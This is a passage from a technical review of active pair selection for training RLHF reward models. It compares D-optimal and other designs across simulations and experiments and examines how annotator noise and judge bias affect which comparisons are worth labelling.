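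The third test uses 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset, with five answers each from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The 100 features come from the random projection described earlier, which reduces each text to 10 numbers. Dope needed 150 rankings to match what APO, the closest rival, achieved with 500. Uniform sampling did worse than APO, so Dope reduced the number of rankings needed by a factor of at least 3.3 compared with uniform sampling. If the answers are equally good, one ranking of five gives about as much information as 5.4 pairwise labels, so 150 rankings give about as much as 800 labels.

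The last test uses 2,000 questions, each with two answers, from a preference dataset published by Anthropic. Here the projection leaves only 6 numbers per text, which gives 36 features. Dope needed 300 labels to match what the closest competing methods, including uniform sampling, achieved with 1,000.

The last two tests use real texts but simulated labels, so they provide less evidence about people than they appear to. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted θ to the preferences in each dataset and then simulated all the labels from the fitted model. The simulated labels therefore omit anything about the original preferences that the projected features cannot express. Such short feature vectors probably also predict the preferences weakly, which would make the fitted logits small. Small logits would favor Dope, because it computes its design from V, as if θ were zero.

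### Designing with an early estimate of the reward

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether Dope would do better with an estimate of θ. They repeated the synthetic ranking test with two answers per question and 500 labels. A *plug-in* design collects some of the labels as Dope would, estimates θ once, and uses the estimate to compute a D-optimal design for the rest.

| Design | Largest squared logit error | Pairs in the wrong order |
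|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.8 | 10.7% |
| Plug-in, θ estimated after 400 labels | 19.8 | 10.4% |
| Plug-in, after 300 | 30.5 | 10.3% |
| Plug-in, after 200 | 65.8 | 11.4% |
| Plug-in, after 100 | 100.4 | 14.2% |
| D-optimal for the true θ | 9.2 | 9.2% |

An estimate of θ from only 100 labels for 36 features is often much too long, and the design then avoids informative pairs. Designing with the true θ would reduce the largest squared error by about 40%, but the plug-in designs achieved none of this reduction. Mukherjee and colleagues see no strong evidence for adopting plug-in designs. That is fair for designs based on a single early estimate, but it does not rule out methods that keep re-estimating θ.

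Dope and the worst plug-in design differ by a factor of 6.4 in largest squared error, but by a factor of only 1.3 in the share of wrongly ordered pairs.

### Re-estimating after every label

Liu and colleagues tested a method that keeps re-estimating θ. Their simulation has five features, 10,000 candidate pairs, 1,000 labels and 20 simulated annotators. Each annotator has a reliability between 0 and 2 that multiplies the logit and varies with the type of question. Their full method chooses the annotators as well as the pairs, so a fair test of pair selection compares versions that assign annotators at random.

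| Choice of pairs, with random annotators | Generalised variance (×10⁻¹¹) | Error of θ̂ | Saving in labels implied by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 190,035 | 3.30 | 1 and 1 |
| Design from V | 463 | 1.84 | 3.3 and 3.2 |
| APO | 282 | 1.99 | 3.7 and 2.7 |
| Sequential design from H | 41 | 1.48 | 5.4 and 5.0 |

*Generalised variance*, the determinant of the estimate's covariance matrix, exaggerates the differences. With five features, doubling the labels divides it by 2⁵ = 32, so uniform sampling would need 5.4 times as many labels to achieve the 4,600-fold reduction in the last row. The last column also converts the error of θ̂ into an equivalent number of labels, assuming the error shrinks like 1/√n.

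A direct calculation for uniform sampling gives a generalised variance of about 170,000 in these units, close to the reported value. The same calculation gives an error of only about 0.65, so the reported errors seem to be on a different scale, although their ratios agree well with the other column.

The design from H has an advantage over the design from V because it also accounts for how reliable each label's annotator is. Differences in outcome variance explain little of the advantage, since the better response wins only about 57% of the time in an average pair and the variances then hardly differ. Choosing the annotators too raises the saving to about 8-fold.

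Liu and colleagues repeated the test with batches of 50 and 100. Batch size should not affect uniform sampling, yet its generalised variance ranged from about 105,000 to 295,000. That range is equivalent to a 23% difference in the number of labels, so smaller differences between methods may be noise. With batches, the saving from V fell to between 2.2-fold and 2.7-fold, probably because the top-scoring pairs in a batch resemble each other.

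In a variant, one feature depends on θ, so the reward is no longer linear. Judging by the error of θ̂, the saving is 3.3-fold for V and 5.6-fold for H with one label at a time, but 1.2-fold and 2.0-fold with batches of 100. The true reward still belongs to the family being fitted, so the variant does not test what happens when the model is wrong.

### Short pairs with close rewards

Zhao and Jun, who aim to get every preference right, simulated a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs have feature differences of length 1 and logits between 0.61 and 1 in absolute value. The other 40 have feature differences of length 0.15 and logits of only about 0.045 to 0.09. Apart from their components along θ, these 40 feature differences all lie along one direction. Zhao and Jun counted the pairs whose estimated logit was further from zero than its estimated uncertainty, and averaged the count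 over 50 runs.

The round-based design settled more pairs than uniform sampling, APO, greedy D-optimal selection and two other methods, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. *Uncertainty sampling*, which always labels the pairs with the smallest estimated logit, did by far the worst. It concentrated on the forty short pairs, and its labels gave little information about the other directions.

Much of this result comes from how the pairs were constructed. The long pairs are more than six times as long as the short ones, so a label on an average long pair gives slightly more information than a label on a short pair, even about the direction that the short pairs share. Labelling the hard pairs is therefore a poor way to resolve them, as in the earlier transductive examples. The budgets also amount to 100 or 200 labels per pair, which is far from normal practice.

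### Why the savings are not hundredfold

An earlier example with one rare pair had a gain ratio of 500, while most of the savings above lie between 2-fold and 5-fold. The pools are much more even. In the synthetic ranking test, the question and answer vectors point in all directions equally often, so a list's prediction variance is proportional to the sum of the squared distances between its answers. For K vectors of length 1, this sum is

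K² − |a₁ + … + a_K|².

It averages K² − K for random vectors and cannot exceed K². The gain ratio of a very large pool is therefore at most K/(K − 1), or 1.33 for four answers. A pool of 400 lists is a little less even, which might raise the ratio to about 1.4.

The measured saving of 1.7-fold is slightly larger than that. Large-sample variances are only approximate with 60 to 100 rankings and 36 features, and savings in labels are sensitive to small differences in loss. If the loss shrinks like 1/√n, making up for a 10% higher loss takes about 20% more labels.

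In the five-feature simulation, the longest pairs can be much more informative than a typical one. The same kind of calculation gives a larger upper limit on the gain ratio, about 14, which is consistent with the larger savings in that simulation. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report prediction variances for the two pools with real texts, so we can't tell whether a few unusual questions account for the 3.3-fold savings.

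Average ranking loss would also hide most of a hundredfold gain. In the rare-pair example, getting the rare pair wrong adds only 0.001 to the average loss, so the G-optimal design could easily look worse than uniform sampling, which is more precise on the common pairs. Reporting the loss on the worst question would be more informative, because a G-optimal design is meant to minimize the largest prediction variance.

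The results also depend on which pool the researchers simulate. *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) compared selection methods on three synthetic datasets, each with two features, and no method was the most accurate on all three.

### Budgets far below what the proofs require

These simulations are most useful for checking whether the methods work at budgets where the theorems give no guarantee. The table uses the earlier condition for Dope's ranking-loss bound, Δ²n > CK⁴d², with reward difference Δ = 1 and C set to 1.

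| Test | Rankings before the bound gives any limit | Rankings in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4 answers, 36 features | 332,000 | 100 |
| Nectar, 5 answers, 100 features | 6.25 million | 500 |
| Anthropic, 2 answers, 36 features | 21,000 | 1,000 |

Dope outperformed the other methods in the synthetic ranking test, even though the test does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires θ to have a length of at most 1 and coordinates that sum to zero, whereas the simulated θ has only positive coordinates and a typical length of 3.5.

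Zhao and Jun's proofs also assume conditions far from those they tested. At 95% confidence, their formula requires about 6 million warm-up labels for the pool of 100 pairs, but the version they simulated uses 75. Liu and colleagues prove only large-sample results, so it is useful to know that the loss in reward under their full method begins to shrink roughly as 1/√n after about 700 labels. That is still 140 labels per feature, and few developers with hundreds of features could collect labels at that rate.

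### Errors that a correct model hides

A simulation in which the linear model is true cannot show the harm of concentrating labels on a few pairs. Suppose a design for five features divides 1,000 labels evenly among 15 pairs, the most an optimal design needs. Each pair gets about 67 labels. If annotators are almost evenly split on a pair, the estimate of its logit has an error variance of about 4/67, or 0.06.

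If each pair's true logit differs from z·θ by its own fixed amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across pairs, the variance rises by 0.25, to about five times its previous size. More labels on the same 15 pairs would not reduce the added 0.25. Uniform sampling spreads the labels over nearly 1,000 pairs, so the same misfit raises the variance of a single label only from 4 to 4.25. A design with a fivefold advantage under the correct model would therefore lose nearly all of that advantage.

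Liu and colleagues tested their method with incorrect values for the annotators' reliabilities. They added random errors of up to 3 to the true values, which lie between 0 and 2, and the method remained stable. But the errors affected only the selection of pairs and annotators, and the labels still followed the logistic model.

Simulated annotators also give an independent answer each time they see a pair, while a person asked the same question 67 times would mostly repeat the first answer. In all of these tests, the method also starts with the right features, or at least the right formula for them. A developer training a neural reward model, however, has to choose pairs using features that will change once the labels arrive.

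## Experiments with neural reward models and fixed embeddings

The simplest way to apply a design to a neural reward model is to treat its features as fixed. The model's last step is a weighted sum of the last-layer features. If the earlier layers never changed, these features could replace the known features in the linear Bradley–Terry model, and the D-criterion would apply unchanged. Two groups have tested this idea on text. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, retrain the whole network after each batch of labels, so the features still change. Zhao and Jun keep the features fixed and fit only the last layer.

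### Designing on the last layer

Shen and colleagues start from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and response together. A small network with three hidden layers of 64 units turns each embedding into 64 last-layer features and then into a reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the network on all the labels so far.
2. Compute the last-layer features of every candidate response. Their differences give z for each pair, and the fitted rewards give its win probability.
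3. Choose a batch of pairs that makes the determinant of H large.
4. Buy the labels and return to step 1, retraining every layer.

Retraining changes the features that the design relied on. If the change is an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or rescaling, it multiplies every determinant by the same factor and the same pairs remain the best. But those pairs may no longer be the best if the new features contain information that the old ones lacked.

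Suppose responses differ in accuracy and politeness, but the network has so far learned only a feature for accuracy. The design then favours pairs that differ greatly in accuracy, regardless of politeness. If the two responses in each selected pair happen to be equally polite, the labels contain no information about politeness, so retraining leaves the feature unchanged and the design ignores politeness again when it selects the next batch. Real pairs will usually differ in politeness by chance, so the network can still learn about it, but the design does not speed this up.

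The design also underestimates uncertainty because it treats only the last 64 of the network's weights as uncertain, out of about 140,000 when the embedding has 2,048 numbers. This matters most in the early rounds, because the network can fit 125 labels perfectly using features that have little to do with the true reward. It then predicts the winners too confidently, which also distorts the outcome variances.

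The true reward may not be linear even in well-trained features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that how well linear models locally approximate a deep network remains understudied. *ActiveDPO*, which proposes a selection method for DPO, criticises the linear reward assumption as too restrictive.

### An argument from empirical Bayes

Shen and colleagues suggest why the shortcut may work anyway. If the last-layer weights have a normal prior with variance v, the rewards of two responses with features f and f′ have a prior covariance of v f·f′. The earlier layers therefore determine which responses we expect to have similar rewards, and training them on the labels amounts to choosing the prior from the data, which statisticians call *empirical Bayes*. Given this prior, a D-optimal design minimises the entropy of the approximate posterior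 for the last layer. A fully Bayesian method such as BatchBALD, the batch version of BALD, also needs a prior for the earlier layers, and a poor choice of that prior may make the method less stable.

The analogy is loose because standard empirical Bayes averages the likelihood over the prior on the last-layer weights, which penalises features that fit the labels only with one particular set of weights. Training a network fits the features and weights together, without that penalty. The design then treats the learned features as certain, which is hardest to justify when there are few labels.

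Shen and colleagues also conjecture that embeddings from large language models are already close to linear features of the reward. If so, the earlier layers have little left to learn, and it hardly matters that they keep changing. This is the more convincing explanation, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the method depend on the quality of the embedding.

### Eight selection methods and a proxy annotator

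Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing a batch.

| Method | Pairs it prefers |
|---|---|
| D-optimal | Batch with the largest determinant of H |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, counting the information from earlier labels |
| Design matrix | Batch with the largest determinant of V |
| Coreset | A few pairs that can stand in for the whole pool when fitting |
| BatchBALD | Labels with the most mutual information with the model's weights |
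| Entropy | Predicted win probability closest to one half |
| Maximum difference | Largest predicted difference in reward |
| Random | No preference |

Entropy and maximum-difference selection are opposites. Entropy selection may choose two near-identical responses, and maximum-difference selection may choose pairs whose winner is almost certain.

In a two-dimensional illustration, the true reward has two peaks, and each method picks 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points in each of four rounds. Two random points typically differ in reward by about 7, so the winner of most comparisons is nearly certain, and avoiding obvious pairs can help a lot. D-optimal selection often compared many points with a single anchor point, much like the star designs described earlier. Entropy selection connected points of similar reward and resembled random selection. Maximum-difference selection compared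 the extremes with many other points.

The main experiments use embeddings from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B. The prompts come from Anthropic's Harmless and Helpful datasets, with 40,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. An existing open-source reward model serves as a proxy annotator, and the same kind of model provides the ground truth for the tests. A good result therefore means the new reward model reproduces the proxy's judgements, which may differ from people's.

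For each test prompt, the language model generates 500 responses. One measure is the rank correlation between the new model's scores for these responses and the proxy's. The other is the proxy's score for the response that the new model ranks first. The two can disagree because a model may order most responses correctly but still rank a poor one first.

When both responses came from the same prompt, the two D-optimal methods did best on the Harmless data. Their results also varied less from run to run, and the other methods were less stable during training. The D-optimal methods led at every batch size, from 125 to 1,000 labels. They did better with smaller batches, whereas the other methods showed no clear trend. Smaller batches mean more frequent retraining, which keeps the features up to date, but they also limit the overlap that the first-order approximation used to choose a batch ignores,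 so the experiment doesn't show which effect is responsible.

Doubling the hidden layer width to 128 units or the number of prompts per round to 1,000 had little effect on the results. This gives mild support to the choice of 64 features, although it does not test how the method performs with a poor embedding.

D-optimal selection also beat the design-matrix method, which leaves out the win probabilities. In simulations by Mukherjee and colleagues, however, a single early estimate of the reward gave no clear benefit over a design based on V. The results probably differ because the network here updates its estimates after every batch. This explanation agrees with the results of Liu and colleagues.

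Shen and colleagues plot their results as curves and do not quantify the lead in labels saved. They ran each experiment with five random seeds. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of five runs extends about 1.2 standard deviations either side of the mean, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference. The lead is more credible because it recurs across embeddings and batch sizes, but these experiments use the same datasets and the same kind of annotator. The code and embeddings are public, so other groups could check the size of the effect.

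### Comparing responses to different prompts

The researchers also let the proxy compare responses to different prompts. In most cases this improved every method, and entropy selection improved the most. This is probably because two responses of equal reward to the same prompt are often similar, while equally good responses to different prompts can have very different features. Cross-prompt pairs therefore provide the large feature differences that entropy selection does not select for. The D-optimal methods still performed best.

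It is less clear that people could supply cross-prompt labels. A proxy scores every response, so it can compare a recipe with legal advice as easily as it compares two recipes. Shen and colleagues note that cross-prompt labels make sense only if all responses have rewards on a common scale, and that they may help little if the reward changes abruptly from one prompt to another.

The proxy's common scale may be partly arbitrary. Training on pairs from the same prompt doesn't determine what constant is added to all of a prompt's rewards, and these constants don't cancel when the proxy compares responses to different prompts. Its answers then partly reflect these arbitrary but consistent constants, which another network can learn. The tests here rank responses within each prompt, so learning the constants doesn't directly improve a network's results. The improvement must come from what the network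 learns from cross-prompt pairs about features that also matter within a prompt. A trial with human annotators would have to show the same improvement even when people find the cross-prompt questions strange.

### Recorded human labels

Zhao and Jun tested pair-selection methods on human judgements from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They computed embeddings with a frozen Gemma 2 model of about 2 billion parameters and fitted only a linear reward to them. Because the embeddings are fixed, any failure must come from the choice of pairs, the fit or the linear assumption. Each method selected pairs in batches of 50, and Zhao and Jun averaged accuracy on held-out pairs over 50 random splits of the data.

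The greedy rule was consistently the most accurate of the six methods. D-optimal selection was strong early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest estimated logits, started slowly and caught up with the greedy rule near the end. The greedy rule roughly follows the better of these two strategies at each stage, because it favours uncertain pairs at first and near-ties later.

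Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design being non-adaptive and ignoring the labels. But their formula for it weights each pair by p(1 − p) at the current estimate of θ, which depends on the labels. A better explanation is their own objection that the D-criterion keeps selecting pairs whose labels improve the estimate of θ without changing any predicted winner.

Each pair in the dataset has one fixed label, so a method cannot query an ambiguous pair again. When the two responses are close in quality, that label depends partly on chance and may mislead the fit. The 50 runs split the data differently but use the same labels, so their average doesn't show how the methods would perform if people labelled the pairs again. Noise in the labels also limits measured accuracy. If people choose the better response 75% of the time, even the true reward will agree with only about 75% of the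 held-out labels.

The *selective sampling* baseline had an unintended advantage. The researchers computed each feature difference z as the chosen response minus the rejected one, so its sign revealed the label. Most of the methods give z and −z the same score, so the sign did not affect them. Selective sampling takes the first pair whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold, so it could favour pairs whose recorded winner the model predicted incorrectly. Even so, the greedy rule's gains in the next test were largest over this baseline.

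That experiment tested whether the fitted rewards can be used to choose good responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and one was chosen using each fitted reward. Two larger reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored the chosen responses. The greedy rule did better than all five baselines at three label budgets under both of these reward models. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

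The published percentages can look large simply because the baseline gained little over a random response. Each percentage is the greedy rule's lead over the baseline divided by the baseline's gain over a random response. If a random response scores 10.0, the baseline's choice 10.5 and the greedy rule's choice 10.6, the relative improvement is 20%, although the scores of the two choices differ by only 0.1.

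### When the linear model is wrong

Statisticians have a more basic objection to designs that only minimise variance. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, studied what happens when an experimenter fits a polynomial to a curve of higher degree. They concluded that when noise and model error matter about equally, the best design is nearly the same as one chosen by considering model error alone. A variance-minimising design accounts only for noise, and typically puts all its measurements on a few extreme points.

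For a straight line between −1 and 1, that means taking half the measurements at each end. A line can always pass through the averages of the two groups, so the measurements cannot reveal a bend in the middle. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (Wiens, 2025) gives formulas for the resulting errors when there are 40 possible points. The table applies them to three designs. The variances are in units of the noise variance divided by the number of measurements, and the biases in units of the squared error of the best possible line, both summed over all 40 points.

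| Where the measurements go | Variance | Largest possible squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Equally to all 40 points | 80 | 1 |
| Half to each end | 54 | 20 |
| Half spread equally, half to the two ends | 61 | 5.8 |

Measuring only at the ends lowers the variance by a third but can raise the squared bias 20-fold. More measurements reduce the variance but don't change the bias, so bias matters more as the budget grows. With 1,000 measurements, a parabola-shaped misfit with a standard deviation about 1.2% of the noise's is enough to cancel the whole benefit. The mixed design keeps most of the reduction in variance and is much less exposed to bias.

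Preference data avoid part of this problem because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the logit. The logit therefore cannot follow a parabola in z, and the fit needs no intercept. Wiens also gives an example of fitting a line through the origin, with three possible points, where the design with the smallest variance has no extra bias. But a reward can still be nonlinear in ways that bias the fit.

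Suppose annotators care about accuracy and length, and each further gain in accuracy counts for less. A difference of 1 in accuracy adds 1 to the logit, but a difference of 3 adds only 1.5. Each unit of length adds 0.7. A D-optimal design would label only the pairs with large differences, (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the fitted model would give accuracy a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.7. If one response is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than another, its true logit is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but its fitted logit is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The model therefore ranks the wrong response higher, and more labels on these pairs would not correct the error because the model already fits them.

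Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, replies that the bias comes from the fitting method rather than the design. The remedy, which resembles that of Sabato and Munos, is to sample points at random, with every point having a positive chance of selection, and to weight each measurement by one over its selection probability. This makes the bias negligible compared with the variance. For a straight line, the best such design samples the ends two to four times as often as the middle. Uneven sampling is therefore still worthwhile when the model is wrong, but it should be much milder than classical theory recommends.

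The preference experiments do not use this remedy. They pick the highest-scoring pairs, so most candidates have no chance of selection, and then fit without weights. D-optimal selection still succeeded in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, but this does not refute Box and Draper, because the experimental setup makes the classical failure unlikely. Each round draws new prompts, so the labels cannot all fall on a few extreme pairs, and the network can fit a reward that is not linear in the original embedding.

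The linear fit by Zhao and Jun is a more direct test, and D-optimal selection stalled there, as expected if the objection is right. But it could also stall under a correct model, because it uses labels on pairs with clear winners. A comparison with random sampling would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model is wrong, random sampling should eventually overtake D-optimal selection and stay ahead until the pool runs out, even when both methods have plenty of labels. Refitting the D-optimal labels with more flexible features would also help.

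Until someone runs such a test, developers can protect themselves by choosing part of each batch at random. Training on random pairs gives the reward model some information about ordinary comparisons, and holding out a few hundred of them can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the selected pairs. With 300 held-out pairs and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

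### A larger independent comparison

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compared rules related to D-optimal selection, though not D-optimal selection itself, on a much larger scale. Thirty language models answered each of about 60,000 prompts, and each active rule chose one of the 435 possible pairs of responses per prompt. A language model acted as annotator by scoring the responses. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained an *ensemble*, a set of small networks on top of the same frozen language model, and checked how much their predicted rewards differed.

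Melikidze and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on each set of selected pairs. Unlike the other experiments, this one tests whether pairs chosen with one model's features are also useful for another model. The table lists the gains over a starting score of 0.290 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The researchers treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

| Rule | Pair it chooses for each prompt | Gain |
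|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible difference in reward | 0.339 |
| DRTS | One response that is probably good and one that is probably bad | 0.312 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain win probability | 0.297 |
| Random | Any two responses | 0.278 |
| DTS | Two responses that are both probably good | 0.224 |

InfoMax is the method most similar to D-optimal selection. When the uncertainty is small, its score is approximately proportional to p(1 − p) times the uncertainty in the logit, whereas the D-optimal score uses the square of that uncertainty. InfoMax also adds up the two responses' uncertainties separately, so it counts shared errors that would cancel in a comparison. Its lead over random selection was 0.019, just within the noise. At this budget, choosing the most uncertain pairs brought little or no benefit for reward modelling.

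DeltaUCB, the winning rule, adds the size of the predicted difference to a pair's uncertainty, while the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun subtracts it. Both rules beat random selection in their own tests, so neither preferring close pairs nor preferring clear winners can be right in every setting. The tests used different annotators and different pools. Thirty models of very different ability produce many more lopsided pairs than an archive with one recorded pair per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues argue that comparing answers with a large gap in quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two similarly strong answers. If they are right, the linear model overstates the value of close pairs, because it assumes that an annotator's answers always follow the same logistic curve.

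## Near-ties, unreliable human labels and biased judges

Rules that favour close pairs depend heavily on how annotators behave when two responses are almost equally good. *Entropy selection* picks the pairs with the largest outcome entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. *Margin selection* picks the pairs whose p is nearest to one half. With only two possible outcomes, both rules rank pairs identically, but their names vary between papers. *CoAct* (2026), which tests selection methods for DPO, uses "entropy" for a rule that picks the prompts for which the language model's output is most uncertain, and "preference certainty" for the rule that picks near-ties.

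Roy and colleagues sample each pair of language models in proportion to p(1 − p). They reason that a few comparisons are enough to recognise a model that wins 90% of the time, so such a pair needs fewer labels than an even match. Their rule gives it 36% as many. This makes sense if the aim is to find the winner of each pair. But like entropy selection, the rule ignores the feature difference z, so it does not measure what a label contributes to estimating θ.

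### Why a coin flip can be informative

It may seem odd to pay for labels on near-ties, since annotators' answers are close to coin flips. For any model of how labels arise, the information that one label gives about a pair's logit is

(slope of the win probability)² / (variance of the outcome),

where the slope is the rate at which the win probability changes with the logit. In the Bradley–Terry model both quantities equal p(1 − p), so the ratio is p(1 − p) too. At a tie they are 0.25, and at a logit of 2.4, the best value with a single feature, they are 0.076. The near-tie's label is about three times as noisy, but its win probability also responds about three times as strongly to a change in the logit, and the formula squares the response.

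The logistic model therefore already accounts for the noise in near-ties. They become a bad choice only if real labels depart from the logistic curve in a way that makes labels less reliable for close pairs than for clear ones, beyond the difference the model already predicts.

### Three departures from the logistic curve

If annotators randomly record the opposite of their preference 10% of the time, a first response that they prefer with probability p is recorded as the winner with probability q = 0.1 + 0.8p. At every logit, the slope of the win probability falls to 0.8 times its old value, and the squared slope to 0.64 times. At a tie the variance stays at 0.25, so the label loses 36% of its information. At a logit of 2.4 the variance also rises, from 0.076 to 0.139, and the loss is about 65%. The loss is larger because a clear pair gives information mainly through the rare labels that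 favor the weaker response, and at this logit more than half of those labels are recording errors.

Random slips therefore make near-ties relatively more valuable. With one feature, the best logit falls from 2.4 to about 1.8. If the developers ignore the slips when fitting the reward, large differences also shrink more than small ones. A logit of 2.4 looks like 1.6, and one of 0.2 looks like 0.16.

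Suppose that annotators cannot perceive small differences and guess whenever the logit is below 0.5 in size. The win probability is then one half throughout that range, so its slope is zero and the labels carry no information about the exact logit. Entropy selection would pick exactly these pairs to label. A developer who fits the usual model would also treat an even split as evidence of an exact tie, which would pull the estimate of a 0.4 logit towards zero.

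A biased judge adds a fixed amount to the logit for something other than quality, such as length, position or style. If a shift of 0.5 favours the worse response, it reverses the majority in every pair with a true logit below 0.5 but not in clearer pairs. Collecting more labels for the reversed pairs only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The selection score doesn't reveal the bias, because the outcome variance hardly changes.

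| True logit | Information left with 10% slips | Information left if annotators guess below 0.5 | Better response wins: no shift, then a shift of 0.5 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 0% | 55%, 43% |
| 1 | 58% | 100% | 73%, 62% |
| 2.4 | 35% | 100% | 92%, 87% |
| 4 | 11% | 100% | 98%, 97% |

The choice of pairs affects the damage from a shift when the features cannot express that shift, because the error in θ then depends on which pairs the developers label. But if annotators favour longer responses in proportion to the extra length, and length is one of the features, the preference changes the weight on length by the same amount under every design.

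These departures affect agreement differently when two people judge the same pair. With 10% slips, agreement cannot exceed 82% even on the most obvious pairs. If annotators guess on small differences, agreement stays at 50% until the gap is large enough to notice. A shift that all annotators share does not show up as disagreement. At an exact tie, a shared shift of 0.5 raises agreement slightly, from 50% to 53%.

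### Human agreement on close pairs

People agree less when responses are close in quality. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) studied how experts judge long answers from six systems, several of them similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports how often a single rater picked the winner chosen by a panel of eight to ten people, who judged responses as text or as audio. For text, the prompts were sorted by quality gap into fifths of only 20 prompts each, and the rates from the smallest gap to the largest were 49%, 56%, 59%, 64% and 78%. The 49% rate is weak evidence of guessing if the gaps come from the same panel's judgements, as they appear to, because a small gap then means that the raters were divided. Even where the panel's preference was clearest, more than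 a fifth of single judgements went against it, which suggests slips or real differences of taste.

Asking the same person to repeat a judgement rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal details, and ten of them repeated 75 judgements in total three days later. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 cases (58.6%) where they had first called one answer slightly better, and in 34 of the 46 (73.9%) where they had called it much better. Chance agreement would be about 41% rather than 50%, because about 18% of judgements in the full study were ties, and a tie on the repeat cannot match an earlier choice of side. With so few judgements, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

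If we ignore the ties, consistency of 58.6% corresponds to a win probability of about 71%, and consistency of 73.9% to about 85%. The researchers therefore kept only the "much better" judgements for their reward model, which left 291 pairs. By the logistic formula, a "slightly better" label would have carried about 1.6 times as much information as a "much better" label for the same feature difference. Discarding the "slightly better" labels is therefore wasteful unless people were guessing, and 58.6% consistency is weak evidence that they were.

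A much larger dataset seems to contradict these results. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyzes HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences released by NVIDIA. For pairs where all the other annotators agreed, it checks whether one held-out annotator agreed too. Agreement was 96.35% when the others had a weak preference and 100% when they had a moderate or strong one. In total, about 118 of 7,165 held-out votes dissented, all on weak preferences.

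The pattern supports the idea that annotators disagree mostly on close pairs, but the disagreement rates are implausibly low for raw human votes. None of the 3,929 votes on the clearer pairs dissented, so annotators would have to make independent mistakes less than about 0.1% of the time. Quality control probably removed many dissenting judgements before the data was released. Developers who estimate annotator noise from such a dataset would underestimate the noise in labels from a new group of annotators.

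People also show hesitation while they read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two responses at least twice. It found no tendency to prefer either position, so position may matter less for people than for language-model judges.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels reflect no preference at all. They accept that a person who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, as the Bradley–Terry model would assume. They are concerned about people who answer only because the task demands it, and about answers that depend on the wording or order of the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's classification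 of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This is strong evidence that annotators' reliability matters, but it comes from judgements of harm rather than close comparisons of ordinary answers, so it does not show that near-ties in general are worthless.

### A test with errors near the boundary

*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) tested margin selection with artificial label errors. It used two-class tables of tumour measurements, banknote measurements and telescope readings rather than preference data. A logistic regression started with 20 correct labels and received up to 100 more, for points chosen either at random or because they were nearest to its current decision boundary. Errors were either equally likely for all cases or more likely for hard ones.

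With clean labels, margin selection beat random selection by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points in accuracy averaged over the learning curve. On the tumour data, this advantage was about one point smaller when hard cases were mislabelled more often than when errors were spread evenly at the same overall rate. The other two datasets showed no such loss. Even with 30% of labels wrong on average, margin selection was at least as accurate as random selection on this measure in every dataset.

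Uy also separated two possible causes of harm. Margin selection may collect more wrong labels, or each wrong label near the boundary may do more damage. To test the second, Uy ran margin selection with evenly spread errors, at the same error rate as among the hard cases. Errors concentrated in the hard cases were no more harmful than evenly spread ones, and on the telescope data they were less harmful at two error rates.

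The result is reassuring only for near-ties whose labels are noisy but not biased. Error rates in the simulation never exceeded 45%, so even the hardest comparisons were labeled correctly more often than not. The simulation therefore didn't cover bias strong enough to make most labels for a comparison wrong.

On the telescope data with clean labels, margin selection raised final accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the share of true events detected at a 10% false-positive rate by 9.2 points. Labels near the boundary improved the classification of close cases but worsened the ranking of clear ones. A reward model affected the same way would pick the correct winner in more near-ties, but its reward sizes would be less reliable.

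### Inflated reliability in school assessment

Schools and examination boards have tried a form of margin selection with human judges for years. In *adaptive comparative judgement*, examiners see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one. A logistic model estimates the quality of each piece, and the software then pairs pieces with similar estimates. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, presented the method as an alternative to marking.

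The usual measure of success is *scale separation reliability*, the estimated share of the variance in the scores that reflects true differences in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can raise this figure above 0.8 even when the judgements are random.

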